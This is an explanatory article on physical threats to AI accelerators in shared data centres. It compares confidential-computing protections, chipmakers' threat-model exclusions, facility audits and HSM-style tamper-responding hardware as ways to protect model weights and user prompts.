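# Physical attacks on AI accelerators in shared data centres: threat models and assurance

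## What an AI server contains and who can touch it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units. Data centres run thousands of accelerators, and many of the companies whose data pass through them own neither the chips nor the building. These data include a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The data also include users' prompts, which may contain medical records or unreleased source code. A physical attack targets such data, or the results computed from them, through the hardware, for example with a circuit fitted under a memory module or an antenna held beside a rack. A server's exposure depends on which of its parts hold the data in readable form and who can get near those parts.

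### Protecting data while a machine works on them

Companies have long encrypted data on drives and networks, but processors compute on unencrypted data, so the weights and prompts have to exist unencrypted somewhere inside a machine that someone else may be running. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a region of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from whoever controls the machine's software. On servers it is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and several can share one physical server under a supervising program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can read everything in an ordinary virtual machine, but the processor blocks it from reading a confidential one. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, extends it to its own chips as GPU confidential computing.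 The customer still has to trust the manufacturer, and the security of a TEE is hard to prove rigorously, as Wang and Oswald (2024) point out in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*.

*Memory encryption* covers data that leave the processor chip for separate memory modules. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs NVIDIA's largely undocumented system from outside. It reports that each confidential virtual machine on the host gets its own temporary key, and that a circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on the way out and decrypts them on the way back. Someone who reads the wires to the module therefore finds only ciphertext.

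*Freshness* is the guarantee that data read from memory are the latest written there, not an older copy. Encryption alone does not provide it. An attacker who saved yesterday's ciphertext from an address can write it back there today, and the processor will decrypt it to yesterday's value. The usual defence is a counter that changes with every write and that the attacker cannot reset to an earlier value. This adds little overhead on a link between two chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how each end keeps its own count of messages, so that a repeated message fails its check. The overhead is high for terabytes of memory, because the processor would need a trustworthy count for every block, and TDX and SEV-SNP do not include this protection. Vendors are sometimes imprecise about this limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing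 Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists replay among the kinds of memory tampering that the hardware detects, which overstates the protection of a server's main memory. The paper measures performance and does not test the security it describes.

*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about what it is and what software it runs. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes short fingerprints of its firmware and settings and signs them. A remote party, called the relying party, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with published reference values. If both checks pass, it sends secrets to the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives model decryption keys as an example and describes the exchange as typically happening once, at startup. A valid attestation shows that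 a genuine chip is running approved software, but not which building the chip is in or who is near it.

### Inside the server

Servers for large models commonly hold eight accelerators. NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, weighs 168 kilograms, draws 14.5 kilowatts, and has 288 gigabytes of memory on each of its eight accelerators. Model weights reach the server from a drive or over the network, pass through the host (the ordinary processors that load work onto the accelerators), and then stay on the accelerators for as long as the model runs. The prompt in each request takes much the same route.

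The drives are the easiest part to remove. A comparable eight-accelerator server from Supermicro has eight front drive bays, and its drives can be swapped while the machine is running. A TEE does not protect data stored on the drives, so software inside the virtual machine must encrypt data before writing it to them or sending it over the network.

The host's memory is in modules that plug into sockets. The Supermicro machine has 32 sockets and takes up to eight terabytes of memory. Weights and prompts are unencrypted inside the processor chip, and they are encrypted in the modules only when confidential computing is on. The sockets let technicians change modules by hand, which also makes them a natural place for an interposer, a small circuit that sits between module and socket and reads or alters the signals.

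The host and accelerator exchange data over PCIe, the standard link for add-in devices. NVIDIA's design treats this link as untrusted. The accelerator cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places the ciphertext in a shared area of host memory called the "bounce buffer". Anyone who controls the host can read this buffer. The accelerator fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it internally. Each message also carries a cryptographic tag that lets the receiver detect any change made in transit.

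Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that the driver sends to the accelerator's control processor and decoded 1,588 command types. They found the contents encrypted but most of the surrounding bookkeeping in plain text. An operator of the host could follow the progress of commands and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them by editing the queue positions. The time that large transfers took also revealed something about their size. None of this reveals weights or prompts, but these pass through closed NVIDIA software. Gu and colleagues could watch that software fetch keys and call encryption functions, but had to mark its security as unknown. A newer method encrypts the PCIe link and removes the bounce buffer. It needs support from both chips and the operating system, and the first pieces reached the Linux kernel only in February 2026.

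Data are in plaintext again inside the accelerator, both while the chip processes them and while they are stored in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor die. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, that HBM sits in the same sealed package as the die, unlike the host's memory modules. Asad and Grunseid write that data stay encrypted in GPU memory, but this is wrong, or at least imprecise, for the B200 they tested. It does hold for NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the package. NVIDIA (2025) states in release notes that this model encrypts traffic to those chips. The company seems to encrypt memory traffic when the wires are exposed and otherwise to rely on the package for protection.

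A firewall on the PCIe side stops the host from reading the accelerator's memory directly. To measure its effect, Gu and colleagues read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a host reaches an H100's control registers. With confidential computing off, about 8% of roughly four million reads returned a value. With it on, 1,042 reads did, and nearly all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what the registers at those 1,042 addresses are for.

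Large models rarely fit on one accelerator, so the eight in a server constantly swap intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fabric. These results derive from the prompts, and in training they include updates to the weights. Whether they travel in the clear depends on the generation of the chip:

- On Hopper, the generation of the H100, the eight-accelerator confidential mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, for reasons of speed.
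- Blackwell, its successor, has encryption circuits for the fabric. The software came later than the chips: in August 2025 NVIDIA's release notes still allowed only one Blackwell accelerator per confidential virtual machine. In the company's forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* a user has since confirmed eight-accelerator B200 systems running with full NVLink encryption.
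- For Vera Rubin, the generation after that, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across an entire rack.

Operators can leave all of this protection off, and the loss of speed used to be a good reason to do so. On a well-configured eight-accelerator B200 server, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3% when a model was answering requests. Training still lost 10 to 13%, all of it from encrypting traffic between accelerators.

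The last part is the baseboard management controller, a small, separate computer on the motherboard with its own network port. Technicians use it to manage servers remotely, and it can change boot settings, install firmware and cut the power. In effect, it gives someone far away many of the powers of a person standing at the rack. Guo and Tomlinson cite known flaws that leak its credentials, open it to full remote access, or let an intruder cross from it into the host. Weights and prompts don't need to pass through the controller. In confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the accelerator blocks every path from the controller to tenant data and leaves only basic health readings available. To defend against malicious firmware, which is a separate threat, the accelerator runs only code that NVIDIA has signed.

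### Who shares the machine, and who else gets near it

A customer can rent a virtual machine, often with a single accelerator attached. Other customers may have virtual machines on the same server, each with its own accelerator, and some providers divide one accelerator between several customers. A customer can also rent the whole server, which avoids sharing it with others at the same time. However, Guo and Tomlinson warn that a tenant whose rental includes direct control of the hardware could plant code in the firmware that starts the machine. That code would survive a complete wipe of the drives and still be there when the next tenant uses the server.

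In the third arrangement, colocation, the customer owns the machines and rents only space, power and cooling, typically in a locked cage in a hall full of other companies' cages. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* treats this as a normal way to house the company's largest systems, which the customer owns and manages and can place in a commercial data centre.

These arrangements bring together people with quite different kinds of access.

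- The *tenant* rents computing and usually never sees the machine. A tenant who serves a model to the public also holds other people's prompts.
- The *server operator* owns or runs the machines, controls the host's software, and employs people who can open the case.
- The *landlord* runs the building and decides who comes through the door. A large cloud company may be its own landlord. A smaller one rents a hall, and its tenants then depend on a landlord with whom they have no contract.
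- The *repair contractor* has a legitimate reason to open machines and swap parts. This is frequent work: Guo and Tomlinson put hardware failures in large AI data centres at daily, sometimes hourly.
- The *shipper* has the machine before its owner does, and may have it again when it goes back for repair.
- The *manufacturer* puts the secret keys into the chips and signs the firmware. No TEE keeps it out.
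- The *state* can put legal pressure on any of the others within its borders, and can intercept a shipment. Guo and Tomlinson name nation-states among those who target servers and accelerators in the supply chain in order to install backdoors.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" between tenants, model owners and data-centre operators, each of whom has reason to fear the other two. This is a fair account of the software side, but it omits landlords, contractors and shippers, who can do harm without an account on the machine. The NIST draft mentions contractors and the hardware supply chain as threats, but leaves the security of the site, building, supply chain and staff to a separate effort.

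### How close an attacker has to come

Wang and Oswald sort attacks by mechanism, but sorting them by how close the attacker must get is more useful for determining who could carry them out.

Some attacks require physical access to the machine. The least invasive involve removing a drive or fitting an interposer. Others disturb a chip's supply voltage or clock to cause an error the attacker can exploit, which is one kind of fault injection. The most invasive involve cutting open the chip's package and putting probes on the silicon. In its threat model, the statement of which attacks its product should withstand, NVIDIA undertakes to stop "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe and on the host's memory. It excludes "sophisticated" ones, which Gu and colleagues take to include opening the package to reach the HBM. Operators, contractors and shippers can all get physical access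 to a machine, and so can a landlord's staff if they have a key to the cage.

Other attacks only require the attacker to be near the server. A working chip draws varying amounts of power and gives off electromagnetic signals, and both can reveal what it is computing. These leaks are called side channels. According to Wang and Oswald, GPUs tend to give off more observable signals than ordinary processors because they use more power. The attacker needs a sensor beside the rack or on its power feed but does not have to open anything, so they could be someone in the next cage or a visiting electrician.

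Tenants with no access beyond their tenancy can use software to carry out a few attacks that exploit the physics of the hardware. The best known is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory rows so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which Rowhammer attacks on GPUs badly degraded a model's accuracy. A tenant may also misuse the voltage and clock speed controls to cause errors, or find a previous tenant's data in uncleared memory. Most published attacks of this kind assume that attacker and victim share an accelerator, so giving each customer whole accelerators removes much of the danger. NVIDIA's confidential mode also wipes memory between tenants and switches off the performance counters that one program could use to spy on another.

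| Closeness | Theft of weights or data | Altered computation | Forged attestation | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the machine | Reading memory or links, taking drives | Restoring old memory contents, inducing errors | Extracting a signing key | Cutting power, breaking parts |
| Nearness | Inferring keys or a model's structure from emissions | Inducing errors with a strong pulse at short range | Only if emissions reveal a signing key | Disturbing power or cooling |
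| A tenancy | Leftover memory, traces in shared caches | Flipping bits in a shared accelerator's memory | Only after breaking into the layer that holds the keys | Overloading power, heat or shared capacity |

Forged attestation is the most far-reaching result. Stealing data from one server exposes only what that server held, but an attacker with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. Relying parties unaware of the theft will then send that machine their secrets.

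Sabotage is the one result that confidential computing is not designed to prevent. Whoever controls the host can stop the work at any time, and NVIDIA and Gu et al. both exclude denial of service from the threat model. Cutting the power does not in itself expose the data, because the keys that protect the virtual machine and its traffic to the accelerator are temporary and a reset destroys them.

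## The case for leaving physical attacks to the data centre

Intel and AMD leave sabotage and most other physical attacks on a running server out of their threat models. Cloud companies that sell confidential computing on these processors adopt the same limits. Under this division of labour, the chip protects against software attacks, while the data centre's physical security keeps intruders away from the hardware. There are good engineering reasons for this arrangement, but it requires customers to trust some of the people whom confidential computing was supposed to shut out.

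### What the chipmakers exclude

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used interposers on a server's memory to get at data inside TEEs. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM on 27 October in a note, *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing*. It wrote that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access, and that it therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Many companies use that catalogue to decide what to fix, so they can easily miss a weakness that has no entry. Intel's note *TEE.fail* (2025) gave the same answer a day later for newer processors and memory.

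AMD replied to TEE.fail on the same day in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), ruling out any fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack that makes two addresses point to the same memory location.

AMD sometimes responds to physical attacks even though they fall outside its threat model. In December 2025 it released firmware fixes for another attack that needs physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Its firmware now also checks for aliased memory at startup and reports in the attestation that it has done so, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). AMD seems to promise no fix for physical attacks but to supply one when firmware can provide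 it. Firmware cannot always do so. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the Battering RAM researchers had confirmed that no software or firmware update would fix the vulnerability.

NVIDIA promises more protection against basic physical attacks than Intel or AMD does. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) extends that promise to the host's memory but relies on the processor makers to protect it, and Intel and AMD decline to defend against interposers. Gu and colleagues likewise describe NVIDIA's threat model as inheriting the processor's assumptions. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's paper would therefore expect protection that the processor makers don't promise.

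Intel's introductory material is vague on the same point. In a white paper on TDX, Intel says the technology protects against "many hardware-based attacks" and that a workload need not trust the platform's operators. The wording is defensible, but a buyer has to find the technical documents to learn which hardware attacks Intel means.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an interposer that discards new writes so that memory keeps old data. The researchers coordinated the disclosure with Intel and AMD. Intel's exclusion already covered attacks of this sort. In its October 2025 note, Intel also placed out of scope a possible attack with a "replay-capable physical interposer", which the security company Fortanix had reported.

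### Why Intel gave up integrity checks

Intel made the underlying choice years before these attacks. Its older TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects an enclave, which is part of a single application, instead of a whole virtual machine. Early versions could detect any change to an enclave's memory, including the return of old contents. They used a tree of check values and counters whose top level stayed on the processor chip, out of an interposer's reach. The tree was practical because the protected memory was small, with an earlier limit of 256 megabytes according to an Intel support note.

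Customers then began to run entire applications in enclaves, on servers with more than one processor. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why the old design did not suit this use. Intel could store more counters on the chip, but coverage would grow only in proportion to the storage. It could instead add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies coverage by eight. The new server processors protect up to 512 gigabytes each, 2,048 times the earlier limit, so the tree would have needed four more levels. Each level takes up memory and gives the processor more to fetch, and this fetching already slowed programs that used a lot of protected memory. Intel removed the tree and kept only encryption, which adds a small delay to each memory access.

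Johnson and colleagues then identified the software attacks the tree had been stopping and found other ways to stop them. Malicious software might, for example, create a second address for an enclave's memory and use it to restore old data. The new design uses a bit in the space for error-correction data to mark each line of memory that an enclave writes, and shuts SGX down if the mark is missing when the enclave reads the line. Firmware also checks at startup that no two addresses inside the protected area refer to the same memory. Intel could therefore claim the same protection against software as before.

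It could not do so against hardware, and the paper states this. Intel's technical paper *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (November 2025) sets out the current position for both SGX and TDX. The table combines the 2025 paper's entries for physical attacks with the 2021 paper's entries for early SGX.

| Protection against a physical attacker | Early SGX | SGX and TDX, standard mode | SGX and TDX, optional integrity mode |
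|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back | Yes | No | No |

Secrecy is only partial because the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. A thief who pulls out a memory module sees each ciphertext once and learns little, but someone who watches the wires for long enough can work out what the repeated values stand for. In 2021 Intel marked secrecy as "Yes" and put this limit in a footnote. In October 2025 it claimed to have stated the limits from the start, which is accurate for altered and replayed data but slightly overstated for secrecy.

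The optional integrity mode on recent Xeon processors restores some of the protection Intel removed. It stores a short cryptographic check value in the space for error-correction data. This adds no memory traffic but leaves less room for correcting ordinary memory errors. Old data still pass the check because their check value was valid when the processor wrote it.

Intel still took physical attacks seriously when it dropped these protections. The same 2021 design kept encryption, tamper detection and replay protection on the link between two processors, because that link runs outside the package and is "open to attack". Intel gave up the full defence only where it added high overhead.

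### Trusting the host with the building but not the software

Removing the integrity tree made SGX faster for every customer but left it less able to protect those worried about attackers with physical access to the server. That trade is reasonable if something else stops those attackers, and data centres already have walls, locks and guards. They would need these anyway, because no chip can keep working after someone cuts its power.

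Physical attacks are also hard to scale. An attacker has to install an interposer in one machine at a time, and someone has to carry it past the guards, whereas a flaw in a hypervisor can expose thousands of servers to one intruder on another continent. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. Victims might never notice a covert attack, so this is weak evidence that none has happened, but it is still a fair reason not to make every customer pay for the defence.

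Asad and colleagues explain that the tenant therefore trusts whoever houses the running machine not to attack it physically, but distrusts whoever operates the hypervisor. They acknowledge that the two are typically the same company. They argue that the recent interposer attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude such attacks from the threat model. This overstates what the attacks confirm, which is that AMD described the limits of its product accurately. A laboratory demonstration can't show whether those limits are in the right place, because that depends on how far the companies that house servers deserve trust.

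A tenant can coherently trust a company in one role and distrust it in another if the tenant fears a rogue employee or an outside intruder. A cloud company can keep its hypervisor administrators out of the server halls and deny its technicians any control of the host's software. DDRop requires both control of the host's software and a brief visit to the machine, so neither an administrator who never enters the building nor a technician without software privileges can carry it out alone.

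The division does not protect a tenant who fears the company itself, because the same management directs both groups of staff. A government with legal power over the company could also compel both. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access, insiders and supply-chain tampering among the ways of getting an interposer into a server. They point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, and they are right that leaving physical attacks to the data centre cannot support that promise. It can support the narrower promise that no single administrator or remote intruder can read a customer's data.

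The boundary is hard to draw even if one accepts the reasons for it. Asad and colleagues count technicians who handle switched-off hardware among the untrusted, but they trust the host of a running machine. A technician might fit an interposer while a server is off for repair, and the attack would begin after it restarts. The tenant would then have to trust a server that an untrusted technician had just worked on.

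Colocation splits the two roles between a landlord and a cloud company. This helps in one respect, since the landlord has no control over the host's software and would need an accomplice at the cloud company. But the cloud company's tenant may not even know who the landlord is. Many landlords also sell a service called "remote hands", and a cloud company that buys it lets the landlord's technicians work on its machines inside the locked cage.

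The keys that sign attestations are a more serious problem. Intel acknowledged in its October note that both WireTap and Battering RAM can be used against SGX attestation keys. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at leisure, and use the key to impersonate a genuine machine. Good security at the tenant's data centre does not help if the tenant sends its secrets to the impostor. Intel says that relying parties should understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. The tenant therefore needs to check whose machine has answered, as well as whether its chip is genuine.

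### What guards and auditors check

Facility security works in layers. Guards and fences control access to the site, and visitors need an escort. Staff pass through a small lobby that admits one person at a time, where they scan a badge and often a fingerprint or palm. Cameras cover the aisles, and each cage or cabinet has its own lock. For the most sensitive rooms, an operator may require two authorised people to enter together so each can watch the other. Technicians erase or shred old and failed drives before they leave the building. Nertney also mentions vetted technicians and isolated management networks, but warns that securing a system starts before anyone switches it on.

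Most of these measures control and record who gets near a machine. They are much weaker against someone who is allowed to be there, and frequent hardware failures give technicians constant reasons to open servers. Two-person access addresses this risk, but only if the second person can recognise a part that does not belong.

Confidential computing was also meant to make this kind of control less important. Asad and colleagues describe background checks and access audits as "administrative rather than cryptographic" and present TEEs as the better foundation. For protection against physical attacks, the tenant again relies on administrative controls.

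A tenant can rarely inspect the building, so it relies on audit reports, most often SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm tests a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion requires the company to limit physical access to data centres, backup media and similar assets to authorised people. Another requires the company to keep protecting equipment until nobody can recover the data on it. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is much better evidence for a tenant because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Auditors typically take samples. They might compare the list of active badges with the list of people who have left the company, or ask for the destruction records of particular drives.

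ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, of which 14 are physical. These include controls on perimeters, entry, monitoring, cabling, storage media, maintenance and disposal. An organisation may leave out controls it considers irrelevant if it gives a reason, and it chooses which sites the certificate covers. A tenant therefore needs to see the certificate's scope as well as the certificate.

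Neither kind of audit requires the auditor to open a server and compare its parts with a known good example. The closest provision, in the ISO 27002 guidance that accompanies ISO 27001, advises organisations to inspect equipment for tampering after maintenance and before returning it to service. The operator carries out this inspection, and an auditor would normally check the record rather than repeat the work. If an authorised technician fitted an interposer during a logged repair, the auditors in both cases could find every control in order.

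There is a further gap when a cloud company rents its data halls. SOC 2 lets a company leave a supplier's controls out of its own report and just list the controls it expects the supplier to have. A cloud company can treat its landlord this way, so its report may contain no test of the guards, cameras or doors that keep strangers away from a cloud tenant's data. The cloud tenant would also need the landlord's report, which landlords usually share only with customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

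## The case for protecting accelerators as hardware security modules are protected

Banks have long had to guard against authorised technicians with bad intentions. Staff and contractors can reach the machines that hold the keys behind card payments, and a thief who copies a key can forge transactions until the bank replaces it. Banks therefore keep these keys in a *hardware security module* (HSM), a small computer that detects tampering with its case and erases the keys before anyone can read them. Some researchers want accelerators to be protected in the same way, so that a tenant no longer has to trust whoever can open the cage.

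### How an HSM defends itself

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes how HSM makers responded to successive attacks. Early models were ordinary microprocessors in metal boxes, with a switch that cut the power when someone lifted the lid. An attacker could drill through the lid, so makers added light and tilt sensors. Later they set the circuit in epoxy resin, hoping that someone would notice the damage if it was attacked. But a person who looked like a maintenance engineer could scrape the resin away in a few minutes and read the wires underneath. Makers then embedded fine wire in the resin, so that cutting into it would break the wire and cause the device to erase its keys.

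IBM extended this idea in the 4758, a plug-in server card that went on sale in the late 1990s. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the card earned the world's first certificate at the highest level of the US standard for such devices. A urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductive tracks surrounds the circuit. The resin around the sheet is chemically similar, so anything that removes the resin will very likely damage a track too, and a break in a track triggers erasure.

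Other defences cover attacks that the mesh would miss. Memory chips colder than about −20 °C keep their contents for many minutes after losing power, which gives an attacker time to cut through the mesh and read them. X-rays can have a similar effect. The 4758 therefore erases its keys when it starts to get cold, and it has a radiation sensor. Solid aluminium shielding and a filter on the power supply reduce the emissions that a side-channel attack needs.

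These protections must also work while the card is unplugged, such as during shipping, so a battery powers the sensors and a small memory that holds the most important keys. According to IBM's (2023) security policy for the 4770, a current descendant of the 4758, the card stores long-term secrets in ordinary flash memory, encrypted with a key that exists only in the battery-backed memory. When a sensor trips, dedicated hardware overwrites the battery-backed memory in less than a millisecond, without involving the card's main software, so nobody can decrypt the secrets that remain in flash.

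The 4770 responds differently to poor operating conditions and to a possible attack. If it gets hotter than 83 °C or colder than 0 °C in use, or if its supply voltage drifts moderately out of range, it stops until conditions improve but keeps its secrets. It erases them if someone penetrates the mesh, if the voltage rises much further, or if the temperature passes about 90 °C, falls below about −38 °C or changes too quickly. A flat battery also erases them. The card can't start without these secrets, so once they are erased it never works again.

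Erasure also leaves the card unable to prove that it is authentic. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, wrote that users must be able to check that they are dealing with an authentic program on an untampered device. IBM initialises each 4770 only once, at the factory, and the private key the card uses to prove its authenticity is among the secrets that become unreadable after tampering. A valid signature from the card is therefore evidence that its sensors have not detected a break-in. Attestation from a server processor provides no such evidence, because the processor cannot detect that someone has opened the server.

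### What a certificate measures

Buyers can't drill into a card to check these claims, so they rely on laboratories. The main standard is FIPS 140-3, which NIST and its Canadian partner administer. It has four levels of physical security.

| Level | What the maker has to provide | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with ordinary protective coatings | Inspects the device and its documents |
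| 2 | An opaque covering, plus seals or a coating that show tampering | Tries to see inside, and to get in without leaving a mark |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, and erasure when someone opens a cover | Attacks the enclosure, opens covers to confirm erasure, tries to probe through vents, and goes beyond the normal range of temperature and voltage |
| 4 | A detecting envelope around the whole device, sensors for temperature and voltage, and protection against induced errors | Tries to cut, drill, grind or dissolve a way through the envelope without causing erasure, and tests the sensors |

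The largest step is from level 3 to level 4. IBM also made a version of the 4758 with level 3 physical security, in which a contact under the cover largely replaced the mesh. The contact detects removal of the cover but may not detect drilling through it. Many commercial HSMs are at level 3, including the one described in Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. The 4770 reached level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard. Its laboratory tested the hardness of the enclosure at −42 °C and 93 °C, because a resin that resists a blade at room temperature may soften or crack at higher or lower temperatures. That validation ends on 21 September 2026, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558*.

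A FIPS certificate covers only what lies inside a boundary that the maker draws. NIST has also been slow to set pass marks for side-channel attacks, so a device can hold a high physical rating without a standard test of how much its power use reveals. The four levels describe a device's features but don't measure how long an attack would take.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, scores the difficulty of an attack. Its general method adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product's design, access to the product, and equipment that the attack requires. An attack worth up to 9 points needs only "basic" ability, and the bands above it are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19) and "high" (20 to 24). An attack worth 25 points or more is beyond even a highly capable attacker.

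The example attack uses a memory interposer similar to those of autumn 2025, which cost between $50 and $1,000 according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The point values below come from the general method, but the judgements about what the attack requires are assumptions.

| Factor | The team that invents the attack | Someone who copies it after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to three months: 10 | Up to a week: 1 |
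| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Less than a day: 1 | Less than a day: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 21 | 9 |

The same attack drops from "high" to "basic" once a good description is available. This makes a score less durable than it looks and helps explain why HSM makers publish little about their defences. Evaluators of smart cards and similar devices use a stricter scale, with separate scores for discovering an attack and repeating it, which are then added together.

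Evaluators score only the attacks that a product's makers undertake to resist. If Intel or AMD submitted a processor with physical attacks out of scope, the evaluator would have no reason to score an interposer. Even HSM makers, whose products are the model for self-defending hardware, rely on assumptions about the building. The European profile for HSMs that support electronic signatures, EN 419221-5, assumes that the device operates in a room with controlled access.

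### Smart cards, TPMs and the accelerator's own root of trust

A smart card, such as the chip on a bank card, is a complete computer a few millimetres across. It has no battery, so it can't respond to an attack while it is switched off. Manufacturers therefore make the silicon hard to read, with a fine metal shield over the circuits, encrypted memory, and sensors that work when the chip has power. Evaluators commonly require these chips to withstand attackers of "high" ability. *Cryptographic Testing*, a public list from the test laboratory atsec, includes an identity application on a smart card at FIPS level 3.

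The *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a security chip found in most business laptops and many servers. It stores keys and a record of what the machine ran as it started. The blog Unmitigated Risk gives the rule for that record, in which each stage of startup takes a fingerprint of the next stage before running it:

new value = Hash(old value followed by fingerprint)

Software can add fingerprints to this record, but it can't add one that returns the record to an earlier value. The TPM can then sign the record for a remote party, or release a key only if the record matches an expected value.

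Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, often relies on that refusal. If the machine started normally, the TPM releases the disk key, which in the common default setting travels to the processor unencrypted. On a laptop with a separate TPM chip, the key crosses wires on the motherboard. In 2019 Denis Andzakovic of Pulse Security read keys from such wires with cheap equipment. In 2024 a researcher known as stacksmashing did so on a Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds, with a device that cost less than $10. Breaking into the chip itself is much harder. When Christopher Tarnovsky did this to an Infineon TPM in 2010, he needed months and a laboratory for modifying chips.

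A startup PIN or an encrypted connection to the TPM prevents this theft. Building the TPM into the processor also prevents it by removing the exposed wires, but this puts the secrets in a chip designed for many purposes besides resisting attack. In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage glitches to extract the secrets of the TPM inside some AMD processors.

Unmitigated Risk argues that HSMs and smart cards are easier to reason about than processor TEEs because they are separate devices with boundaries "you can hold in your hand", rather than states inside a chip with billions of transistors. This is a good argument for HSMs, but separateness helps only if the secret is used inside the boundary. The disk key that a TPM protects, for example, is used outside the TPM. NVIDIA avoided this particular mistake by encrypting the traffic between the host and the accelerator.

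The accelerator's own root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds its identity keys and checks the first code to run. Like a smart card, it has no battery, but it shares its silicon with a very large processor. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, NVIDIA's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at level 2. That is higher than the security coprocessor in AMD's "Turin" server chips and a TPM engine from Nuvoton, both of which atsec lists at level 1. Level 2 requires that tampering leave signs, which help only if someone inspects the module, but it does not require the module to respond to tampering. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) shows that a module for NVIDIA's newer Vera processor entered review in September 2026.

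| | HSM (IBM 4770) | Separate TPM chip | Processor TEE | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Processor, working memory and master keys | Keys and the startup record | The processor chip; main memory is outside, in encrypted form | The processor die and, in large models, its HBM |
| Response to opening | Erases its keys and never works again | None while switched off | None | None that NVIDIA has published |
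| Resistance to probing and glitching | Mesh and sensors; no public physical break | Good for the chip, poor for its wires | Memory wires exposed; glitching has worked on AMD's security processor | "Sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope |
| Independent certification | FIPS 140-2 level 4 | Common Criteria in many cases; FIPS level 1 for Nuvoton's engine | FIPS level 1 for AMD's "Turin" coprocessor | FIPS 140-3 level 2 for the H100 |
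| Power | At most 75 watts, the limit of a PCIe slot | Less than a watt | Hundreds of watts | Up to 1,200 watts |
| Throughput | Thousands of signatures a second on current HSMs | A few signatures a second | A whole server's work | About 3 terabytes a second from memory on the H100 |

### The argument for HSM-grade accelerators

Petrie and Aarne (2025) make the most detailed case for this standard in *Part II* of a series for the UK research funder ARIA. They want AI developers to be able to prove what they have and have not done with their accelerators. Under domestic regulation, a cloud company could vouch for its customers, but two rival governments that signed an AI treaty might find nobody they would both trust inside their data centres. The hardware would then have to provide the proof, and the data centre's owner would be the most likely attacker.

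Their proposal pairs a small processor that monitors the accelerator's work with a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. They argue that the enclosure could build on existing technology, since makers of cryptographic coprocessors have used tamper-responding cases for decades. When they wrote, they counted four devices with the top FIPS rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

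The same reasoning applies to ordinary tenants who distrust the company that runs their machines, because that company can also open the machines. Cost doesn't obviously rule out tamper-responding cases, since banks pay for them to guard keys that may be worth less than the weights of a leading AI model.

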